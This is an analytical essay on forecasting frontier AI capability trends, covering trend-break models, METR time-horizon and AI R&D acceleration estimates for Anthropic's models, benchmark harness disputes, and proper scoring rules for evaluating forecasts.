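A score far above the trend line has four common explanations. The measurement may be wrong. The model may be an exception whose successors return to the line. Capability may have jumped to a higher level and then kept improving at the old pace. Or the trend may have become steeper. A single score fits all four equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the next few models.

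Suppose a model scores six points above the trend line, and its successors come out every three months. Under the faster-trend explanation, suppose also that growth sped up six months before the high score, so the extra growth is three points a quarter. The table shows how far above the old line later results would be, on average, under each explanation.

| Explanation | Same model, fresh tasks | First successor | Second | Third |
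|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off exception | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting jump | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Faster trend | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Only a fresh test of the same model can separate measurement error from a one-off exception. The first successor's score gives good evidence on whether the gap is temporary. Telling a lasting jump from a faster trend takes longer. The expected scores under the two differ by only three points at the first successor, little more than ordinary scatter, and by nine at the third.

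### A trend whose level and slope can move

The local linear trend model, a standard tool in time-series forecasting, puts these explanations into three equations:

score: yₜ = μₜ + uₜ + eₜ

level: μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + vₜ

slope: bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here μ is the level of the trend in period t and b is its slope. Measurement error, e, and the new model's own departure from the trend, u, affect only that period's score. A shock to the level, v, shifts every later score by the same amount. A shock to the slope, w, changes later scores by an amount that grows each period. The textbook version merges u and e into one noise term, since they can't be told apart with only one score per model. If v and w are always zero, the trend is a straight line.

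In these equations the slope affects the level one period later, so a change of slope can't put a model far above the line all at once. If a faster trend explains a six-point gap, the models just before it should already have been drifting above the line, which a forecaster can check.

Forecasters usually fit the model with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next score by adding the slope to the level. After each score, the filter adds a share of the prediction error to the level and a smaller share to the slope. These shares depend on the sizes of the noise and the shocks. If the standard deviations are two points for the noise, one point for the level shocks and half a point a quarter for the slope shocks, the shares settle at 58% for the level and 16% for the slope.

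With those settings, a score six points above the forecast raises the level by 3.5 points and the slope by one point a quarter. The forecast for a year later rises by 7.4 points, more than the original six-point miss. If the next model falls on the old trend line, most of this increase disappears, and the forecast for a year after that model is only 2.9 points above the old line. If the next model is instead seven points above the old line, the forecast for a year after it is 11.5 points above that line.

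The filter divides every surprise in the same proportions, as shrinkage does under the normal model, so even a huge outlier is split into part noise, part jump and part change of slope. For a large surprise, a forecaster can do better by giving each explanation its own probability and updating those probabilities as results from new AI models arrive.

### How a second high score changes the odds

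Suppose the first score is six points above the trend line, and a forecaster gives a 70% probability to the two temporary explanations combined, 20% to a lasting jump and 10% to a faster trend. Ordinary scatter has a standard deviation of two points. If the gap is temporary, the next score should be near the line, give or take two points. After a lasting jump, it should be about six points above the line, give or take 2.8, because the forecaster has only one noisy score from which to estimate the jump. On a faster trend, it should be about nine points above the line, give or take 3.6.

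The second model then scores five points above the old line. Compared with a temporary first gap, a lasting jump makes that score about 15 times as likely, and a faster trend makes it about seven times as likely. The new probabilities come from multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Before the second score | Second score 5 above | Second score 1 above |
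|---|---|---|---|
| Error or one-off exception | 70% | 16% | 95% |
| Lasting jump | 20% | 69% | 5% |
| Faster trend | 10% | 15% | under 1% |

A second high score thus makes it very likely that the gap will last, but gives only weak evidence of a faster trend. If a third model scores 11 points above the old line, the probability of a faster trend rises from 15% to about 60%. If it is again five points above the line, the probability of a lasting jump rises to about 90%.

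This calculation assumes that the scores have independent errors, but two models from the same company can both score too high if the tasks happen to suit that company's models. It also assumes that the second model is a true successor. A smaller or cheaper model may fall on the old trend line because of its size, in which case its score provides little evidence about the trend for the company's largest models.

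### OpenAI's o3 in April 2025

When o3 came out, a forecaster had good reason to treat it as an outlier. On METR's second task suite, a trend that starts at GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches 52 minutes by mid-April 2025. METR measured two hours for o3, which is 1.2 doublings higher. But the combined error in GPT-4's and o3's horizons is about 0.65 doublings, so chance could have produced much of the gap. There was also still little other evidence of faster progress.

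The later record-setting models stayed above the old line.

| Model | 50% horizon | Doublings above the old line |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 h | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 h | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 2.3 |

These results make a temporary gap very unlikely. Up to December, they fit a lasting jump followed by growth at the old pace. Only Opus 4.6 points clearly to a faster trend, and its horizon is the one METR could measure least precisely. The table uses figures that METR published in 2026, so nobody could have run this exact test at the time.

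Shrinking o3's score toward the trend would have made the forecast for GPT-5 worse. With a spread of half a doubling around the trend and the noise in o3's measurement, the formula keeps 65% of o3's gap from the trend and gives it a horizon of 89 minutes. Extending that estimate at the old pace predicts 2.2 hours for GPT-5. Extending o3's measured horizon of two hours at the same pace predicts 3.0 hours, which is closer to the 3.6 hours that METR measured.

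Not every model released after o3 confirmed the jump. Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week as GPT-5, had a horizon of about 2.3 hours when converted to the new suite. A forecaster who followed only Anthropic's models that summer would have seen little progress beyond o3. A similar problem arose in 2026, when a second Claude model followed Mythos Preview within days.

### Where to put the break before Mythos Preview

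Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimated how much its trend had steepened, and the estimate depended on when the steeper trend was assumed to begin. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the steeper trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

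Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If one model is r points above the old line and the new trend started T years before it, the new slope has to make up the gap in that time:

new slope = old slope + r/T

The table applies the formula to Mythos Preview's gap of 5.8 points and the old slope of 13.6 points a year, for three possible break dates. The table's slopes differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic fitted its lines to all the models.

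| Start of the new trend | New slope, points a year | Multiple of the old slope | Change in slope if the score is 2 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier | 29 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 48 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 30 days earlier | 84 | 6.2 | 24 |

The score is the same in every row. Moving the break closer to the outlier spreads the same gap over less time, so the slope rises and any luck in the score affects it more. A forecaster who looks at the chart and puts the break just before the highest point will nearly always find a dramatic acceleration. It is safer to choose the break date for a reason independent of the scores, such as a new training method, or to average over many possible dates.

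Each break date also had a problem in April. If the trend had steepened at Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 should have been about three points above the old line, but by the essay's reading of the chart, it was almost exactly on that line. Placing the break at Opus 4.6 avoids this problem, but the estimate of the new slope then depends almost entirely on one score. A lasting jump or a one-off exception fitted those few points at least as well as a steeper slope.

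### Forty hours, 87 hours and METR's answer

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the steeper of Anthropic's two slopes to get its 87-hour horizon. A speed-up of 4.28 times turns two months into 8.6 months of ordinary progress. At one doubling every three months, that makes 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The slower estimate of 1.86 times, which differs only in the choice of break date, would have given 1.24 doublings, or about 28 hours.

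Only one piece of evidence in the essay didn't depend on the index. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. According to the essay, this meant the model's 50% horizon was probably above 40 hours. But three tasks is a very small sample, and they came from Anthropic, the model's developer.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the past relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons to forecast a lower figure of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, and six hours at 80%. He suggested watching the 80% figure because a 40-hour horizon would be above the range METR can measure.

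In May METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval includes Todd's estimate and excludes the 87-hour figure, although METR's suite can't reliably measure horizons that long. It also includes the old trend, since a line through GPT-5 that doubles every 131 days reached about 13 hours in early April. The measurement therefore ruled out little except a horizon shorter than GPT-5.2's.

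### Four possible causes

Todd considered several causes for the high score, which roughly match different explanations in the table at the start of this section. A fluke would disappear when someone tested the model again. Unusually heavy spending on training would bring later progress forward, and the next models would fall back toward the line unless Anthropic could keep raising its spending at the same rate. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier Claude models, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times as large. A model that had learned general skills for long tasks, or AI that made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, would lead to a faster trend.

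Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said that the people involved had received no significant help from AI. Such an advance would most naturally produce a lasting jump, because later models can use it too. Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

Todd thought a fluke or unusually heavy spending was the most plausible explanation. He doubted that AI had sped up the research enough to matter. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Todd estimated that a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*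 also calls a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that staff got as much done as they would have by working four times as fast without AI.

### Mythos Preview on the public index

Opus 4.7's return to Anthropic's earlier trend was weak evidence about Mythos Preview's successors. Opus 4.7 belonged to a cheaper series of models, and Anthropic must have trained much of it before it could benefit from Mythos Preview.

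Critics also argued that Mythos Preview was not far from the trend on the public ECI. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a chart by Ramez Naam that showed this. Todd gives an outside estimate of about 161 for the model's public score. Epoch AI's line through record-setting reasoning models stood at about 159.5 in early April, so the model would have been about 1.5 points above it.

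This figure and Anthropic's 5.8 points come from the same data, but they are residuals from different trend lines. As a reader of Todd's essay explains, Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare Claude models with OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the best in the industry, so a new model could be well above Anthropic's own line but close to the industry-wide one. On this account, Mythos Preview had mostly caught up.

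The conversion was rough. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that at least one older Claude model on Naam's chart doesn't match its public score. Todd heard that 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale by setting the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. Correcting this would put Mythos Preview even closer to the public trend.

The public index showed little sign of a faster trend for several months. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, less than a point above the line, and Fable 5.1 scored about a point below it in September. By early autumn, a forecaster with only these scores could reasonably have concluded that the critics were right.

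### METR's assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

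This is much better evidence of a slope change than Anthropic had in April, because the new trend covers a year instead of two to four months. Over a year, a two-point error in the last score changes the slope by only two points a year. The data also included models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that METR called them Models 2, 3 and 4, and that their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

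Those three models correspond to the later successors in the table, and their results kept moving away from the old trend line. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times.

A forecaster who adds unreleased models to a public series has to date all the models the same way. If the public models have release dates and the internal ones have the dates their training finished, the internal ones appear too early. At 14 points a year, a two-month difference adds more than two points to each internal model's residual and makes the recent slope look steeper than it is.

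METR's broader estimate was less precise than the index result. It put the pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It reflects the judgement of most of the project's staff and covers only well-specified tasks. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the index result also varies more than its interval suggests when METR changes the method.

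Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. A forecaster can treat the 1.9 as a measurement and the "about twice" as an expert judgement that partly relies on it, so counting them as two independent results would overstate the evidence.

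### What Anthropic said about its own pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

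McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". On 10 November, before its stock market listing, the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the statements can both be true, because the system card covers a single model while the prospectus describes the company's direction. Since Anthropic's determination rests partly on models it expects, it is itself a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement.

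### Spending, catch-up and a slow baseline

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but the growth rate had not risen enough to explain the steeper trend. This counts against Todd's second explanation for the year as a whole, although heavy spending may still have helped Mythos Preview.

Hiring, new data and research breakthroughs are harder to rule out. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises METR's view that any of these could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. In the local linear trend model, one breakthrough raises the level once, so keeping the slope high for a year would take a series of breakthroughs or something that makes them more frequent.

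METR thinks that most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess for AI's share is 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the causes simply add, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

The public evidence for that share is weak. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, concludes from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The conclusion assumes that the new code is as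 good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

Part of the steeper line could come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high gives an extra 13.5 points in a year. Catching up would explain all of that increase only if Anthropic started almost a year behind them and finished level. Todd says Anthropic was behind on the ECI, but a gap that large in late 2025 seems unlikely. A smaller gap could have contributed a few points. Any speed-up from catching up should end once Anthropic draws level.

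A slow baseline would also make the multiple too high. METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the multiple falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. This changes the comparison with the past, but not the number of points Anthropic is now gaining each year. Someone extending Anthropic's current line for another six months can therefore largely ignore the baseline, which matters more to a forecaster who expects the pace to return to normal.

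The index may exaggerate the change. METR warns that it focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and Todd's best guess is that it contains more coding and agentic work than the public ECI. Companies can also train harder for the benchmarks they use internally. METR also lists errors in the other direction: some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

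### Which of the April forecasts held up

METR's later result of 1.9 times is close to the lower of Anthropic's two estimates, which was 1.86 times with a break at Opus 4.5. The agreement is partly luck, because Anthropic's figure depended heavily on one score. Anthropic's other estimate, 4.28 times with a break at Opus 4.6, is far above the top of METR's interval.

Mythos Preview also looks less exceptional in hindsight. If Anthropic's slope rose from 13.6 points a year to 1.9 times that in October 2025, the new line was about six points above the old one by early April, almost exactly where Mythos Preview scored. On that assumption, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which seemed to confirm the old trend, were four or five points below the new one. The forecasters who took Opus 4.7 as proof that the old line still held were therefore wrong to treat Mythos Preview as the outlier, at least for Anthropic.

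*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* was right to leave open the possibility of a faster trend while judging that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Its main scenario, in which horizons double every month instead of every three, is a threefold speed-up, slightly above the top of METR's interval. The milder scenario, in which they double every two months, is a 1.5-fold speed-up, at the bottom of the interval. If horizons keep pace with the index, METR's central figure implies a doubling about every seven weeks.

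Todd's caution also looks sensible for the time. He wrote that one model should have little effect on the best estimate of the trend, and that the next one or two big releases were the evidence to watch. He gave too little weight to a lasting speed-up, but his doubt that AI had produced Mythos Preview's jump is compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. Marcus was right that the model was close to the industry's trend, but that was never strong evidence about Anthropic's own pace.

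A new slope is a noisy estimate, so a forecaster can shrink it too. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up implies a standard error of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the forecaster believed beforehand that a developer's pace rarely changes by more than a factor of 1.8 in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula then keeps 78% of the change, and the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.65. A forecaster who thinks the method or the baseline adds further error should shrink the estimate more.

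That figure applies only to Anthropic. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best public ECI score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the old trend. Anthropic's pace affects the industry's record only when Anthropic holds it, as it has since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. That score is about six points above the public line and has no successor yet. The same was true of Mythos Preview's score in April, but METR's findings make a faster trend more likely this time. Applying the shrunken speed-up to the public trend of 14 points a year gives 23 points a year. A forecaster who thinks the old pace and this faster one are equally likely should expect the record to rise by about 19 points over the next year. They should revise that forecast as soon as it is clear from another developer's models whether that developer has sped up too.

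## Scoring forecasts without rewarding exaggeration

A forecast such as a 19-point rise in the ECI record can be scored only if the forecaster says in advance which published result will settle it. Otherwise people can dispute the outcome, because the same model can have very different scores on the same benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, in which models explore unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results came out on the day Astra launched.

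A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model keeps between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. If a model scored above 80% only with the Provider Adapter harness, a forecaster who had given a 20% chance to a score above 80% would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the Standard result counted and 0.64 if the Provider Adapter result did.

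Specifying "the official leaderboard" would still have left unclear which harness counted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the leaderboard at first excluded custom harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for a different setup, and ARC Prize has listed results from both harnesses since Astra's launch.

The number of attempts matters too. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. Astra's Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across the six levels of reasoning effort ARC Prize tested, so "Astra's score" usually means the best of six runs. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run cost more than $17,000. Anyone writing a question that relies on an organisation's rules should therefore specify what happens if the organisation makes an exception.

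A forecast's score can also depend on the source of the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI altered five figures on its launch page after publication. One of them, an older model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. Many outlets, including The Next Web, had also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

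Finally, ARC Prize may publish a result up to 30 days after a model's release, so a model released on 20 December could have no score by the end of the year. A workable rule would use the highest score ARC Prize publishes by 31 January 2027, on the Semi-Private tasks with the Standard harness, for any model released by 31 December 2026. The rule should also specify whether later corrections count and what happens if the benchmark's version changes.

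For a test of shrinkage, the outcome must also be a new measurement, because the raw estimate has no error when scored against itself.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Some natural scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but stating 100% lowers it to 0.30. The Brier score squares the distance, which makes the expected penalty 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating now makes the score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe.

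The table gives the main scores for an outcome y. Lower is better for all of them.

| Score | What the forecaster states | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | a number x | the distance between x and y |
| Squared error | a number x | (x − y)² |
| Brier score | the probability p of an event | (1 − p)² if it happens, p² if it doesn't |
| Log score | a probability density f | −ln f(y) |
| Pinball loss | the quantile q at level a | a(y − q) if y is above q, (1 − a)(q − y) if it is below |
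| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | a full distribution F | ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz |

A forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by stating the median of their distribution, and expected squared error by stating the mean. For a yes-or-no event, the log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It penalizes misplaced confidence much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens, having given it a 0.1% chance instead of 1% raises the log score from 4.6 to 6.9, but the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998.

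In the CRPS formula, F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a simple formula for a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s. With d = (y − m)/s, it is

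CRPS = s × [d(2Φ(d) − 1) + 2φ(d) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can compare single-number forecasts with full distributions. If a forecaster states only quantiles, twice the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced levels approximates the CRPS. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the M5 forecasting competition used a scaled score of this kind.

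### How hours and log hours pick different winners

Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 32 hours when the trend line is at 8 hours. If σ is 0.87 doublings and τ is 0.5, the retained share is a quarter and the shrunken estimate is 11.3 hours. On a log scale, the raw forecast is a normal distribution centred on 32 hours with a standard deviation of 0.87 doublings, and the shrunken forecast is one centred on 11.3 hours with a standard deviation of 0.43 doublings. Testing on a much larger set of fresh tasks then gives a horizon of 20 hours, with negligible error.

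| Score | Raw, hours | Shrunken, hours | Raw, doublings | Shrunken, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 12.0 | **8.7** | **0.68** | 0.82 |
| Squared error | 144 | **75** | **0.46** | 0.68 |
| Pinball loss, 90% quantile | 4.9 | **3.0** | **0.18** | 0.24 |
| CRPS | 8.0 | **6.3** | **0.40** | 0.59 |
| Log score | **3.7** | 4.5 | **1.1** | 1.9 |

The first two rows use the medians as the single-number forecasts. The shrunken forecast scores better in four of the five comparisons in hours, and the raw forecast scores better in all five in doublings. The ranking changes because an outcome of 20 hours is closer to 11.3 than to 32 in hours but closer to 32 as a ratio. For absolute error, this reversal happens whenever the outcome lies between 19.0 hours, the geometric mean of the two forecasts, and 21.7 hours, their ordinary average.

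The difference in log scores is 0.8 on either scale. Brier scores don't depend on the scale either, but they do depend on the threshold. The raw forecast gives an 88% chance that the horizon is at least 16 hours, and the shrunken forecast gives 12%. The horizon is in fact above 16 hours but below 24, and the chances they give for at least 24 hours are 68% and under 1%. The raw forecast therefore scores better at the first threshold and the shrunken one at the second.

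*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) examines the same problem in COVID-19 forecasts. For a quantity that grows exponentially, errors on the original scale penalise overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. On a log scale the two errors count equally, and the score measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate. When Bosse and colleagues used a log scale to rescore seven models' forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the models' rankings on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but their rankings by average score changed considerably.

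For time horizons, the log scale is usually better because measurement errors are multiplicative and the trend is expressed as a doubling time. Averaging scores in hours also gives almost all the weight to the latest and longest horizons. Forecasters have to choose the scale before the outcome is known. Bosse and colleagues warn that dividing by the later observed value, as a percentage error does, can make a score improper. Taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS, instead of the forecasts and outcomes, also makes the score improper.

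### Why calibration isn't enough

Calibration checks compare stated uncertainty with what happened. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, which should be about 80% for 80% intervals. A more detailed check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. In the example above, 20 hours is at the 22nd percentile of the raw forecast and the 97th of the shrunken one.

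For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many forecasts. If they cluster at both ends, the forecasts are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the forecasts are too wide. If the forecaster sets τ too low, models from above the trend line will land at high percentiles and models from below it at low ones.

A forecaster can pass both checks without knowing much. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and random noise of equal variance. An ideal forecaster saw the signal each time. An uninformed one never saw it and always issued the same wide distribution. A third saw the signal but issued forecasts that were, at random, half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide.

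| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Uninformed | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Randomly wrong | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The PIT values were also close to uniform for all three. The CRPS separated them because it rewards narrow distributions (sharpness) as well as calibration. In frontier forecasting, the counterpart of the uninformed forecaster gives every new model the same historical range of residuals, regardless of the model's size, developer or other benchmark results. That range would pass a coverage check if the spread of residuals stayed the same.

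Width alone is no better a guide. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty varied over time and compared ways of setting 95% intervals. One method had an average width of 3.79 and another 4.00, and both covered 95% of outcomes. But the narrower method sometimes shrank its interval to a single point just when the outcome was most uncertain. They compared the methods with the interval score, which for an interval from l to u meant to cover a share 1 − α of outcomes is

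(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

With the sign set so that lower is better, the wider method averaged 9.55 and the narrower one 10.64.

At 95% confidence, each point outside the interval adds 40 to the score. The regression interval for early November 2026 runs from 165 to 171 ECI points, so Claude Fable 5.2's result of 174 gives it a score of 6 + 40 × 3 = 126. An interval from 160 to 176 scores 16. If the result had been 168, the narrower interval would have had the better score, 6 against 16.

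### Beating a simple baseline

An average score means little by itself, because some periods are easier to predict than others. Forecasters therefore compare it with a baseline's score on the same outcomes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty / baseline's average penalty)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 100%, and forecasts no better than the baseline have 0%. Forecasters should compare frontier forecasts with at least three baselines: no change, a straight line and a damped line. The table starts each baseline at GPT-5's ECI of 150 in August 2025 and compares its prediction with the best score a year later, 162.5. The last column gives the skill of a forecast that missed by two points.

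| Baseline | Forecast | Error | Skill of a two-point miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 12.5 | 84% |
| Straight line, 15 points a year | 165 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Damped line, 0.9 a quarter | 161.6 | 0.9 | −122% |

Beating the "no change" baseline is easy when the trend is strong, so high skill against it may show only that the forecaster knew scores were rising. One date is also not enough to choose between the other two baselines, since Astra's score soon reversed their ranking.

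If the forecasts are distributions, the baseline needs to be one too. For wind speeds two hours ahead, Gneiting and colleagues built a no-change baseline by taking the latest speed and adding to it each of that method's 19 most recent errors. Someone forecasting frontier AI capabilities can do the same with a trend line's past forecast errors, though there are far fewer of them.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Bosse and colleagues consider the use of skill scores established and largely unproblematic. With only a dozen forecasts, it is safer to publish the average penalties of the forecaster and each baseline alongside the ratio.

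### The forecaster's dilemma

After a record such as Claude Fable 5.2's, people ask who predicted it. Suppose 20 models come out and two score far above the trend line. One forecaster gave each model a 10% chance of doing so, which matched the actual rate, while another gave each a 90% chance.

| Forecast | Brier score, all 20 models | Brier score, the two jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.09 | 0.81 |
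| 90% every time | 0.73 | 0.01 |

The second forecaster looks excellent when judged only on the jumps. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that selecting cases this way can discredit even a forecaster with all the available information. In the paper's simulation, a third of the variance in outcomes was predictable and the rest was noise. The best possible forecast had an average squared error of 0.67, while an "extremist" who always added 2.5 standard deviations to that forecast had an error of 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the best forecast.

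Because luck contributes to the highest outcomes, an honest forecast usually falls short of them. Shrunken estimates will therefore look too inaccurate if they are tested only on models whose high scores held up, and too accurate if they are tested only on models whose scores fell back. This problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the forecaster who exaggerated no longer scored best on the extreme cases once most of the variation was predictable.

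If forecasts are scored only when the outcome exceeds a threshold, forecasters do best by reporting their beliefs as if they already knew it would. Someone who gives a jump above the threshold a 10% chance then has an incentive to report 100%.

It is fair to select cases by what forecasters knew or said beforehand. For example, we could collect every model whose first score was at least four points above the trend line and compare how the raw and shrunken estimates did on a fresh test. We could also collect every occasion on which someone predicted a jump. Collecting only the jumps that lasted is unfair because it selects cases by their outcome.

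### Giving extremes more weight

Someone who cares mainly about large jumps can use a threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) can be 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. The score still includes every model, even those that land on the trend line, so a forecaster who keeps predicting jumps gets a worse score for the ones that don't happen.

A rough version adds up the Brier scores at a few high thresholds. The table shows this sum for the earlier raw and shrunken forecasts, using thresholds of 16, 32 and 64 hours.

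| Horizon on fresh tasks | Raw forecast | Shrunken forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 10 hours | 1.03 | 0.02 |

The raw forecast scores better if the horizon is 20 hours, but if the horizon is only 10 hours, it is penalized for giving long horizons too much probability. A score computed only for horizons above 16 hours would leave out that penalty.

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this kind of weighting ranked the extremist last again, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecast. But a forecaster who ignored the predictable part scored 0.019, almost as well as the best. The ordinary CRPS separated those two more clearly, giving 0.57 to the forecaster who ignored the predictable part and 0.46 to the best forecast. Lerch and colleagues also found that statistical tests using the unweighted log score were often better at identifying the right forecast, even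 when researchers were interested in extremes.

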